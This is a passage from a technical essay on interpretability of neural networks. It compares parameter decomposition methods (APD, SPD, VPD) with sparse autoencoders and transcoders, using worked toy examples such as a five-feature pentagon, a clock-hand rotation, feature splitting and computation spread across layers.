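The network has d outputs, and f_o is output number o. The gradient ∇f_o lists how fast that output changes with each weight. Its dot product with P_c, which is the sum of each rate times the component's value for the same weight, gives a first estimate of the effect of removing the component. In the six-weight network with matrix rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the gradients for those four weights on the input (1, 1) are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The sum piece (2, 2, 2, 2) therefore has an attribution of 12, and the difference piece (1, −1, −1, 1) has an attribution of 0. Both match what happened when we removed the pieces. The estimate can fail in larger networks, for example when an attention head attends so strongly to one position that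 small changes barely affect its attention.

APD then sets s_c(x) to 1 for the components with the largest attributions and 0 for the rest, and compares the sum of the ones it kept with the original network:

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\,P_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big)$$

D is any measure of the distance between two outputs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared hidden activations, because otherwise the chosen components could produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's.

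The loss for simplicity replaces rank with singular values. Any matrix splits into rank-one pieces whose reading directions are all at right angles to one another, and whose writing directions are too. The singular values are the sizes of these pieces, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. APD uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_{\text{kept }c}\;\sum_{l}\;\sum_{m}\lambda_{clm}^{\,p}$$

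where the first sum covers only the components that APD kept for the input, λ_{clm} is singular value number m of component c in matrix l, and p is between 0 and 1. With p = ½, two singular values of 1 add 2 to the loss, while one of 2 and one of 0 add only 1.41, so training favours matrices of low rank. There is a side effect. Reducing a single singular value from 1 to 0.81 lowers its contribution from 1 to 0.9, although the rank is still one. The idealised loss gives no such advantage to smaller components.

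The full loss is the faithfulness loss, plus β times the minimality loss, plus α times the simplicity loss.

### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues' paper. The network receives five numbers and has to return the same five numbers, but it has to pass them through a space of only two dimensions. Its formula is

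$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

The matrix W has two rows and five columns and compresses the input into two hidden activations. Its transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands them back into five numbers, and b is a list of five constants called biases. In the training data, each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

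Trained networks of this kind often arrange the columns of W as the corners of a regular polygon. For illustration, take a pentagon whose corners are 1.2 from the centre, and set each bias to −0.45:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.37&-0.97&-0.97&0.37\\0&1.14&0.71&-0.71&-1.14\end{pmatrix}$$

If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the hidden activations are (1.2, 0). Wᵀ expands them to (1.44, 0.44, −1.16, −1.16, 0.44). The last four numbers are interference, since the other features are absent. Adding the biases leaves all four negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the output is (0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly right.

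W splits naturally by columns. The first piece keeps the first column and sets everything else to zero:

$$Z^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The other four pieces do the same for the other columns. Each has rank one, because it reads a single input and writes in a single direction, and the five add up to W. If we run the same input with Z⁽¹⁾ in place of W, the expanded vector is (1.44, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the output is again (0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other four pieces contributed only interference, which the ReLU removed, so one feature needs one piece. We can also leave in any fraction of any of the other four, since what they add can't overcome the bias.

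This correspondence between features and pieces depends on the features being rare. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1. Their columns point in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancel, and the hidden activations are (0.23, 0.71). The second column is closest to that direction, so the output is (0, 0.44, 0, 0, 0). It omits both features that are present and includes feature 2, which is absent. If we keep only the first and third pieces, the output is all zeros, so the second piece matters here even without feature 2. Two or more features occur together on only about 2% of inputs, so such errors add little to the average training loss. But they are part of what the network does, and a decomposition has to handle them somehow.

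### Comparison with singular value decomposition

The standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the right-angled pieces described above. It gives at most as many pieces as the matrix's smaller dimension, so it gives two for the pentagon. The two rows of W are one possible pair. The first row combines all five features, so it corresponds to nothing in the data. Because the pentagon is symmetrical, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid SVD.

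Braun and colleagues also used a larger version with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions. Here the column split has 40 pieces and SVD has at most ten. An input with k features present needs k column pieces, but it generally has some component along all ten SVD directions, so it needs all ten SVD pieces. The column split therefore uses fewer pieces only when k is below ten.

Counting bits makes the comparison slightly less favourable to the columns. Each column piece in use needs an index as well as an attribution, and log₂ 40 is 5.3. The ten SVD pieces always occur together, so they form one component and need no index. With α = 16 the totals are:

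| Features present (k) | Column pieces | Bits, columns | SVD pieces | Bits, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 160 |
| 7 | 7 | 149 | 10 | 160 |
| 8 | 8 | 171 | 10 | 160 |
| 10 | 10 | 213 | 10 | 160 |

If each feature is present 5% of the time, an average input has two features, and fewer than one input in a thousand has eight or more. The columns are then the much shorter description. If half the features were usually present in the data, the same matrix would have a different shortest description.

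SVD can still be useful on real models. Ahmad et al. (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found that parts of transformer circuits respond strongly along particular singular directions, although some of those directions were hard to interpret. SVD finds large, independent directions in a matrix, and these sometimes coincide with what the network uses. But it can't find more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions.

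### How well APD found the columns

To score APD, Braun and colleagues took each column of W, found the component whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction, and measured the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between the two columns. A perfect result is 1 on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues later repeated the test with their new method, SPD.

| Model | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
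|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD got the directions almost exactly right, but its components were 7–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss, which is lower for smaller components, conflicted with the minimality loss. They also suspect that interference played a part. If the original network sometimes outputs a feature that isn't present, APD can reproduce the error by putting a little of one column into another column's component. The shortening almost vanished in SPD, which has no simplicity loss because its pieces have rank one from the start. That fits the first explanation, though SPD also differs from APD in several other ways.

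Training APD was difficult. Braun and colleagues call the two-dimensional version "very brittle". It worked only when they took the attributions from APD's reconstruction of the network instead of from the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. They kept 432 components for each batch of 2,048 inputs, close to the average of about 512 features per batch. On a separate network with hand-written weights, small changes in the settings produced very different results, and they acknowledge that the run they present is cherry-picked. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same answer from different random starting points.

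Braun and colleagues consider the columns reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms because they are faithful, minimal and simple, the same three properties that APD selects for. Finding the columns shows that the training procedure can reach the decomposition that best fits the definition. It is much weaker evidence that the definition is right, and it gives someone who rejects the definition no reason to change their mind. I think the pentagon calculation is more persuasive, because anyone can check that one column alone processes one feature.

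### Which description should be short

People who work with activations can appeal to the same principle, so their disagreement with people who work with parameters is partly about what to compress. Braun and colleagues point out that *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats SAEs as lossy compression. An SAE describes an activation vector by the indices and values of its active latents, and a good dictionary keeps that description short without losing too much accuracy.

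APD, SPD and VPD try to shorten the description of the weights that matter on each input. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of that description "merely a proxy measure". They want a short description of the whole computation, including what happens when the network's nonlinear functions combine the pieces.

In the pentagon, when features 1 and 3 are present, a list of the pieces that matter contains pieces 1, 2 and 3. The list is short and accurate, but it doesn't show that pieces 1 and 3 cancel each other, or that piece 2 responds to what is left over. Most of the difficulty of understanding a large network could lie in such interactions. A decomposition with few active pieces that interact in complicated ways might be harder to understand than one with more pieces that mostly add up.

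Nobody has yet built a decomposition method around the length of the whole computation. Braun and colleagues mention a related idea from a 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues, which proposes measuring how well someone understands a network by how much their explanation shortens a proof about the network's behaviour. This measure at least takes the whole computation into account.

### Rank depends on the layers

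Apollo Research describes the sum of the ranks as a proxy for description length, and this proxy has two known faults. One is that rank is defined for a single weight matrix. Suppose one network stores a fact with a rank-one piece in one layer, and another stores the same fact by adding half the effect in each of two layers. The two networks do the same thing, but the second mechanism has a total rank of two, so with α = 16 describing it takes 16 more bits each time the network uses it.

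APD can still find mechanisms that cross layers, but this extra penalty biases it against them. Braun and colleagues would like a measure that gives the same value whenever two networks run the same algorithm, however they arrange it among their weights. Such a measure could not depend on layers, which rules out rank. They suggest a variant of the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, but call the idea speculative. The coefficient roughly measures how much freedom the weights have to change without making the network perform worse. A mechanism that places few constraints on the weights would count as simple, wherever those weights are. None of the three methods uses this measure.

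### Several jobs in one rank-one piece

The other fault is that a matrix can have the lowest possible rank and still do several jobs. If eight pieces read different directions v₁ to v₈ but all write in the same direction u, then

$$u v_1^{\top}+u v_2^{\top}+\dots+u v_8^{\top}=u\,(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_8)^{\top}$$

and the sum has rank one. The same thing happens if the pieces share a reading direction.

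Bushnaq and colleagues describe ping pong superposition, a theoretical network that packs 64 small circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. A decomposition could use 64 rank-one matrices, one for each circuit, or eight rank-one matrices, one for each group. Either way, exactly one matrix matters on any input, so a loss that only counts active matrices gives both decompositions the same score.

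The idealised loss does even worse, because it is lower for the eight groups, which hide the individual circuits, than for the 64 separate circuits. The rank is one in both cases, but an index into eight components takes 3 bits and an index into 64 takes 6. The total is therefore α + 3 bits for the groups and α + 6 bits for the separate circuits.

VPD's frequency penalty, which falls on subcomponents that matter often, is meant to prevent this. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the incoming activations pointed along the reading direction and another when the activations pointed against it. The formula is

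$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}|g^{l}_{b,t,c}|^{p}\,\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}|g^{l}_{b',t',c}|^{p}\Big)$$

A batch has B texts, each with T positions. The number g is the causal importance of subcomponent c of matrix l at position t of text b, and p is an exponent that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. If every causal importance is 0 or 1, a subcomponent that matters at n positions contributes n log₂(1 + n) / (BT).

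This penalty grows slightly faster than n, so it favours splitting a subcomponent that does several unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does eight such jobs and matters at 800 positions. It contributes 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700. If it is split into eight subcomponents that matter at 100 positions each, they together contribute 800 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300. The split saves about 3 bits per use, which is as much as the idealised loss adds for the longer index. VPD's training loss has no term for the index, so the penalty makes it favour separate circuits when the two options are otherwise equal.

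Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason based on coding. A computer stores each subcomponent with a limited number of bits, and this rounding introduces a small error. With b bits the error has a size of roughly 2⁻ᵇ. If the subcomponent matters at n positions, the rounding disturbs the output at all n of them, so the total damage is about n times the damage at one position. To keep the total below a fixed limit, a subcomponent that matters more often needs more precise storage. If the damage at one position grows as the size of the error to the power q, the number of bits must satisfy

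$$b>\frac{1}{q}\log_2 n+\text{constant}$$

With q = 2, for example, each doubling of n requires another half bit of precision. Sending b bits each time the subcomponent matters then adds a term proportional to n log₂ n to the total, as in the penalty.

The argument relies on some convenient assumptions, for example that rounding does about equal damage for every subcomponent and every input that needs it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. I think the coding argument makes the penalty plausible but does not derive it.

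### Whether there is one shortest description

If mechanisms are defined by the shortest description of a network, it helps if there is only one such description. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by running VPD on their language model from different random starting points and matching each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, compared with 0.13 for subcomponents before training. For complete rank-one pieces, the average was 0.28, up from 0.01 before training. The runs clearly have something in common, but they don't find the same set of parts.

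When trained in the usual way, to reproduce activations layer by layer, transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained to match the network's final output, as VPD is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35, so their higher scores came from the training objective. Someone who works with activations can still reasonably say that their standard method gives more repeatable answers than standard VPD.

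Low agreement could mean that training stops before it reaches the shortest description, or that many descriptions are about equally short. Bushnaq and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. Networks are easy to train partly because many settings of their weights work well, and there may likewise be many equally faithful decompositions. The researchers consider faithfulness to the computation more important than finding the same decomposition every time. They may be right, but if several sets of components meet the definition equally well, it is hard to call any one of them *the* mechanisms of the network.

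### What a feature would be

A definition of mechanisms also gives a definition of features, which the field has never agreed on. Braun and colleagues criticise three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered in 2022. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat OR car" is as good a feature as "cat". If it must be a property that people can interpret, then networks can't have features for concepts people don't yet understand. Under the third definition, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This defines a feature of one network by reference to parts of another, and it may leave out features that need several dimensions.

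Braun and colleagues instead define a feature by the mechanism it activates. In the pentagon, the presence of input 1 is a feature because it makes the first column necessary. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the property, and it doesn't refer to any other network. It also excludes regularities that the network doesn't use, like the circle in the network that only computed x + y.

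Studying parameters might also explain why features have the geometry they do. Bussmann and colleagues found an SAE latent for Einstein that points in a similar direction to latents for physics, Germany and famous people. These are separate entries in the SAE's dictionary, which doesn't explain why they are similar. Braun and colleagues expect that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction, but they have no experiment to support this.

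Not every mechanism gives a useful feature. For example, every input activates a rotation layer, so the corresponding feature is just the property of being an input. Braun and colleagues accept that mechanisms and features are different, and say components are better understood as steps in an algorithm than as representations of the input.

"Cat OR car" is a harder test for the definition. If a network handles cats with one rank-one piece and cars with another, merging them gives a component of rank two. With 1,024 components and α = 16, describing the network's computation then takes 42 bits for every cat or car instead of 26, so the definition correctly keeps the pieces separate unless cats and cars nearly always appear together. But if both pieces write in the same direction, perhaps because both words make "the" more likely to come next, their sum has rank one, and a definition based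 on rank alone merges them into "cat OR car". VPD's frequency penalty would usually separate them, but whether the network has one feature here or two would still depend partly on how often cats and cars appear together in its training text.

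## Feature splitting: one linear map described by many features

The number of features that dictionary learning finds in a network depends on the size of the dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same model had three base64 latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for stretches that encoded ordinary text. For some layers, this feature splitting doesn't stop at any natural dictionary size, which makes it more than a minor nuisance.

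### A clock hand turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a network represents the time of day as the hand of a 24-hour clock, a vector of length 1 in a two-dimensional plane. Midnight is (1, 0), 6:00 is (0, 1), noon is (−1, 0), and each hour takes up 15 degrees. A layer that works out the time three hours later has to turn the hand by 45 degrees, and one matrix does this for every time of day:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&-0.707\\0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}$$

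R has rank two, so building it takes two rank-one pieces, for example one per column. Nearly every time of day needs both pieces, so together they form a single component.

A transcoder has to imitate the layer with latents that each read one direction and write one direction. A latent's activation can't be negative, so four latents, one for each end of the two axes, reproduce the rotation exactly. Two of them are active at most times. But training rewards having fewer active latents, and a transcoder with one latent per hour needs only one at a time. Its 9:00 latent fires when the hand points near 9:00, and writes the direction for noon. The output is slightly wrong between the hours, and adding latents makes the error smaller:

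| Latents | Spacing | Active at a time | Largest error (% of hand's length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 1 | 38 |
| 24 | 1 hour | 1 | 13 |
| 96 | 15 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| 1,440 | 1 minute | 1 | 0.2 |

With one latent active, a larger dictionary is always somewhat more accurate, so there is no size at which splitting stops. Braun and colleagues make this point about linear maps in general, and add that splitting also makes circuits harder to read because more latents means more connections between them. If the dictionaries on both sides of the clock layer have 1,440 latents each, there are about two million possible connections, all of which follow from the four numbers in R.

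### Larger dictionaries on real models

Real dictionaries grow for more than one reason. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the error in reconstructing the activations changed. A drop in error meant that the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant that the smaller SAE already represented much the same information, which was now counted twice.

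Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. So some of the added latents capture new information, which is a good reason to train a larger dictionary. The other 879 latents were variants of existing ones, and some resembled several at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

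To decompose such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of the larger GPT-2 SAEs, and it learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

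The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent with its nearest ordinary latent, then retraining the part that chooses which ones to use, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. In a separate test, the language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

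This is decent evidence that latents in large dictionaries are often compounds, but weaker evidence about what they are compounds of. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so the list above is missing a good deal of "Einstein", and a meta-SAE of a different size would presumably give a different list. Leask and colleagues say their methods do not identify the basic units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

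The Einstein example also raises the question of feature geometry, or why latents point in the directions they do. On the clock, the latents for 9:00 and 10:00 have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but a dictionary lists them only as two entries. Such rings occur in practice. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 latents forms a cycle for the days of the week. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post introducing SPD, counts the unexplained geometry among the main limitations of SAEs.

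Braun and colleagues' view that the weights explain such geometry is clearly right for the clock layer, where one matrix can serve every time of day only because the times lie on a circle. To test this view for Einstein, one could find components that read the physics direction, remove them, and see whether the model gets worse at predicting text about both Einstein and other physicists.

### Why adding up is not enough

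Braun and colleagues' first argument against splitting was that components must add up to the network's weights, so if R is already complete, adding another component would make the sum differ from those weights.

The argument fails if one of the components never has to do anything. Take twelve rank-one pieces, where piece k reads the direction of k o'clock and writes the direction three hours later:

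$$P_k=(R\,d_k)\,d_k^{\top},\qquad d_k=\begin{pmatrix}\cos 15k^\circ\\ \sin 15k^\circ\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=0,\dots,11$$

Twelve pieces are enough for 24 hours because each one also covers the hour opposite its own. For example, the piece for 3:00 gives a negative reading at 15:00, so it writes the opposite direction, which is correct for 15:00.

If we use only the piece nearest to the current time, the output is exactly right on the hour and off by at most 13% in between, as with the 24 latents in the table. This ring of pieces uses one component at a time, while the true decomposition uses two, so a penalty on active components is lower for the ring.

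The twelve pieces add up to 6R rather than R, because each also responds to times near its own. But we can add a thirteenth component equal to −5R and declare that it never matters. The total is then 6R − 5R = R, as required. With a suitable filler, a ring of any size also adds up to R, so this requirement doesn't limit the number of components.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example in the VPD paper. Each training input gets its own component, which produces the network's output on that input and matters only there. One filler component then makes all the components sum to the network's weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output exactly, using one component at a time. But it is only a lookup table, which anyone could write without examining the network and which would be useless on a new input.

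For each weight matrix, VPD deliberately adds a filler term, the remainder, which is the original matrix minus all the subcomponents. The subcomponents and the remainder therefore always sum to the original matrix, however bad the subcomponents are. A separate penalty keeps the remainder small, but the main protection against false components has to come from elsewhere.

APD's attributions did give some protection beyond the sum constraint. In the clock example, the filler's attribution at midnight would have been five times that of the midnight piece, so APD could hardly have treated the filler as inactive.

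Even so, APD seems to have split a component in one of its own test cases. The network had 50 neurons and computed a simple function of each of 100 inputs. APD split the matrix from the neurons to the output into about 100 components, one per input. Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed the same network with SPD and found 50 rank-one pieces that were nearly always used together, so the whole matrix counts as one component. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of how many components to keep active.

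### Every mixture has to work

SPD and VPD remove the loophole by requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of ablations among the idle components, so a filler component can't just stay switched off.

Both methods multiply each subcomponent by a factor, or mask, between its causal importance g on the input x and 1:

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

With an importance of 0.3 and r = 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.65. The masks give a new version of each weight matrix,

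$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\,\Delta$$

where v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is VPD's remainder. The remainder always has importance 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The last step is to run the network with these matrices and compare its output with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}=D\big(f(x,W),\,f(x,W')\big)$$

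For language models D is the KL divergence. Ideally the loss would be close to zero for every possible choice of the numbers r.

At midnight, the false ring has one important piece, eleven idle pieces and an idle filler. The eleven idle pieces together contribute five times the correct output, and the filler contributes minus five times:

| Eleven idle pieces | Filler | Output as a multiple of the correct one |
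|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 |
| half on | half on | 1 |
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 6 |
| off | on | −4 |

In the first three rows, all the idle parts move together and the ring looks perfect. The fault appears only when they move separately.

The ring could still pass without the filler if each of the twelve pieces were scaled to a sixth of its strength, because the pieces would then add up to R by themselves. But almost all of them would matter at every time of day, so the importance penalty would be about six times as high as for the two columns of R. Training should therefore converge to two pieces. The lookup table fails for a similar reason, because components made for other inputs would switch on and corrupt the output.

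Researchers can also combine explanations if the idle components can take any setting. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on one sentence, and another set explains its output on a second. A network built from both sets then still gives roughly the right output on both sentences. In principle, researchers could start with single sentences and work up to an account of bracket closing, then of punctuation, and so on. With the lookup table, two explanations that were each perfect alone would interfere when combined.

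The two training methods also avoid the shortcut of setting every mask exactly equal to its importance. The first row of the table shows this setting, where the ring does best. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they could easily get near-perfect scores on it by training for it, but that those scores would mean little. Their decomposed language model does worse with these exact masks (a prediction loss of 2.99) than with random ones (2.84). The original model's loss is 2.71.

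### Random masks and adversarial masks

Nobody can test every mixture, so the methods differ in which ones they try. SPD draws each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and one draw per training step turned out to be enough. In the ring at midnight, the average output over many draws is exactly right because the idle pieces and the filler cancel. But single draws have a mean squared error of 2.5, for an output whose squared length is 1, so the ring clearly fails the test under random masks.

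VPD's adversary adjusts the numbers r by gradient ascent, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. To save computation during training, it keeps its values from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step. In the ring, the adversary would find one of the last two rows of the table, where the squared error is 25.

The difference between the two methods grows with the number of components. Suppose a thousand idle subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half up and half down. With random masks the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.09. An adversary can keep the 500 that shift the output up and remove the rest, for an error of 5. Training on random masks would barely penalize these shifts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD without the adversary, they could then find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random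 guessing.

Since the published VPD decomposition still fails under a long adversarial search, this training discourages false components but doesn't rule them out.

### Tests on small networks

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method directly on a linear map. They inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Like the rotation, this matrix is a single rank-two operation that nearly every input needs. Of the 20 subcomponents available for it, SPD used two, which added up to the identity matrix, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. In the larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, SPD used ten subcomponents. APD did not find the right components in either network.

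Splitting came back when the penalty on causal importance was too strong. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, SPD then divided the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as APD had. The reconstruction was poor and the importances fell well below 1, so a careful user would have noticed the problem. The VPD paper traces most of the splitting to an implementation detail that let masks drop slightly below zero. Preventing this largely eliminated the false splitting.

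### The capacity test

Nobody knows the right number of components for a language model, but it's possible to check whether the number found keeps growing as the budget increases. Bart Bussmann ran this test on the 67-million-parameter model for the VPD paper. He trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the subcomponent budget of the main decomposition, or about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. For comparison, he trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. He counted how many subcomponents or latents were active at least once in every million tokens.

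| | Smallest budget | Largest budget | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 19,456 | 155,648 | 6,500–7,000 at every budget |
| Transcoders | about 4,000 | about 32,000 | nearly all, at both sizes |

When both budgets grew eightfold, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion, while the number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed flat. VPD's accuracy and the number of subcomponents active at a time also stayed about the same, so the extra capacity went unused. (The figure of about 10,000 subcomponents for the main decomposition is based on a different definition of "in use".) Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

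The flat line is impressive, but the steep one is harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues found that a larger dictionary also picks up new information. In addition, these transcoders are TopK dictionaries, which are often trained with an extra term that revives unused latents. Such a term would push the count towards the dictionary size whether or not the additional latents were useful.

Bussmann therefore also checked whether the latents were splitting. He counted two latents as a match if the directions they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller ordinary transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents from the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

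The 57% is good evidence that transcoders split. The 2.7% is less informative, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often don't match. Even between runs with the same budget, the best matches for writing directions averaged only 0.48, below Bussmann's threshold. A subcomponent needs at least two matches to count as split, so a low figure was likely even if some splitting took place.

### Splitting as a choice of resolution

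Many people who work with dictionaries don't regard splitting as a failure. Leask and colleagues recommend treating dictionary size as a practical choice, by training several sizes and using the one that suits the task, such as steering a model or removing some of its knowledge. Goodfire similarly describes larger SAEs as showing behaviour "at different resolutions", but means this as a criticism.

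The practical view is clearly right for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a network is processing a time in the morning will find 24 labelled latents more useful than the matrix R. The latents are less useful for predicting what a layer will do on unfamiliar inputs. If the training text only included times between 6:00 and midnight, the transcoder might have no latent for 3:00. The nearest latent would be 45 degrees away, and the transcoder's output would be wrong by 71% of the hand's length, while R would still turn the hand correctly.

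VPD doesn't entirely avoid the choice of resolution either. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that setting the frequency penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs. The number of subcomponents in use therefore depends on the strength of the penalties. This is still an improvement, because researchers can provide more subcomponents than needed without changing the result.

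Bushnaq and colleagues suggest making the level of detail adjustable by replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with a scale. A user could then see only the few subcomponents with the largest effects on an input, or add more until the description is complete. The subcomponents would stay the same at every setting, whereas dictionaries of different sizes have different latents.

Activation methods might get some of this benefit from nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs. Training requires the first part of the dictionary, and each larger part containing it up to the full dictionary, to reconstruct the activations reasonably well by itself. The first part therefore has to keep broad latents, so narrow ones can't replace them. Goodfire acknowledges promising results on splitting and circuit analysis from these dictionaries and from cross-layer transcoders. In the capacity test,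 however, cross-layer transcoders grew like ordinary transcoders. The test didn't include nested dictionaries, which would have been the more demanding comparison.

### A stable number of unstable parts

Some of the variation between VPD runs is harmless. The rotation R can be split into two rank-one pieces by columns, by rows or in infinitely many other ways, so two runs could find completely different pairs that sum to the same rotation. The same was true of the identity matrix, where only the sum of SPD's two pieces was meaningful.

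If that were the whole explanation, grouping the pieces into components should make the runs agree much better, but it only raises the average similarity of the best matches from 0.28 to 0.32. A better grouping method might find more agreement, since Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned theirs carefully and it can't yet join pieces that act at different positions in a text. For now, the number of parts VPD finds in this model is much more reproducible than the parts themselves.

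## Computation spread over several layers or attention heads

Every example so far has fitted inside one layer. But nothing in training requires a computation to finish in the layer where it starts, or to have its own attention head. If computations are spread over several layers or heads, anyone who studies these one at a time will find fragments and may mistake them for mechanisms.

### One job in two layers

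A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Suppose the vector has three slots. The first holds an input x, the second should end up holding ReLU(x), and the third is used for an unrelated computation.

A neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(x) and adds 0.6 times the result to the answer slot. Because the neuron also serves other jobs, it adds 0.2 times the result to the unrelated slot. A neuron in the second layer reads x again, adds 0.4 times ReLU(x) to the answer slot and subtracts 0.2 times ReLU(x) from the unrelated one. For x = 5, this gives:

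| | Answer slot | Unrelated slot |
|---|---|---|
| First layer adds | 3 | 1 |
| Second layer adds | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 |

A dictionary trained on the first layer's output has to describe (3, 1), and one trained on the second layer's output has to describe (2, −1), each of which looks like a different mixture of two jobs. An SAE trained on the residual stream after both layers gets the clean answer, (5, 0), but doesn't show how the network computed it. A researcher could notice that the two fragments always appear together, but in a real model many unrelated latents also do.

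In parameter space the job is a single vector, (1, 0.6, 0.2, 1, 0.4, −0.2), which lists each neuron's reading weight followed by its two writing weights. Removing the whole vector changes the output from (5, 0) to (0, 0).

APD looks for such vectors directly, though it is biased towards single layers. SPD and VPD find the parts separately and need a further step to join them.

### Dictionaries that cover several layers

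People who work with activations have built dictionaries for this problem. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers together, so a single latent could stand for (3, 1) in the first layer and (2, −1) in the second. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders as ways to follow features that change from layer to layer, which SAEs trained on single layers miss.

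*CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent has a separate writing direction for every layer it can write to. One latent could therefore read x before the first layer and write (3, 1) in the first layer and (2, −1) in the second, so the complaint about single-layer dictionaries doesn't apply to these transcoders.

But this latent reads x once, while the network reads it twice. Suppose that on some unusual input an attention layer between the two neurons erases x. The network's second neuron then adds nothing, and the output stays at (3, 1). The transcoder still predicts (5, 0) because it read x before the erasure. The parameter vector gives the right answer because it includes the second neuron's reading weight. If x is never erased in the training text, the transcoder and the parameter vector make the same predictions there,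 so the transcoder's score does not reflect the difference.

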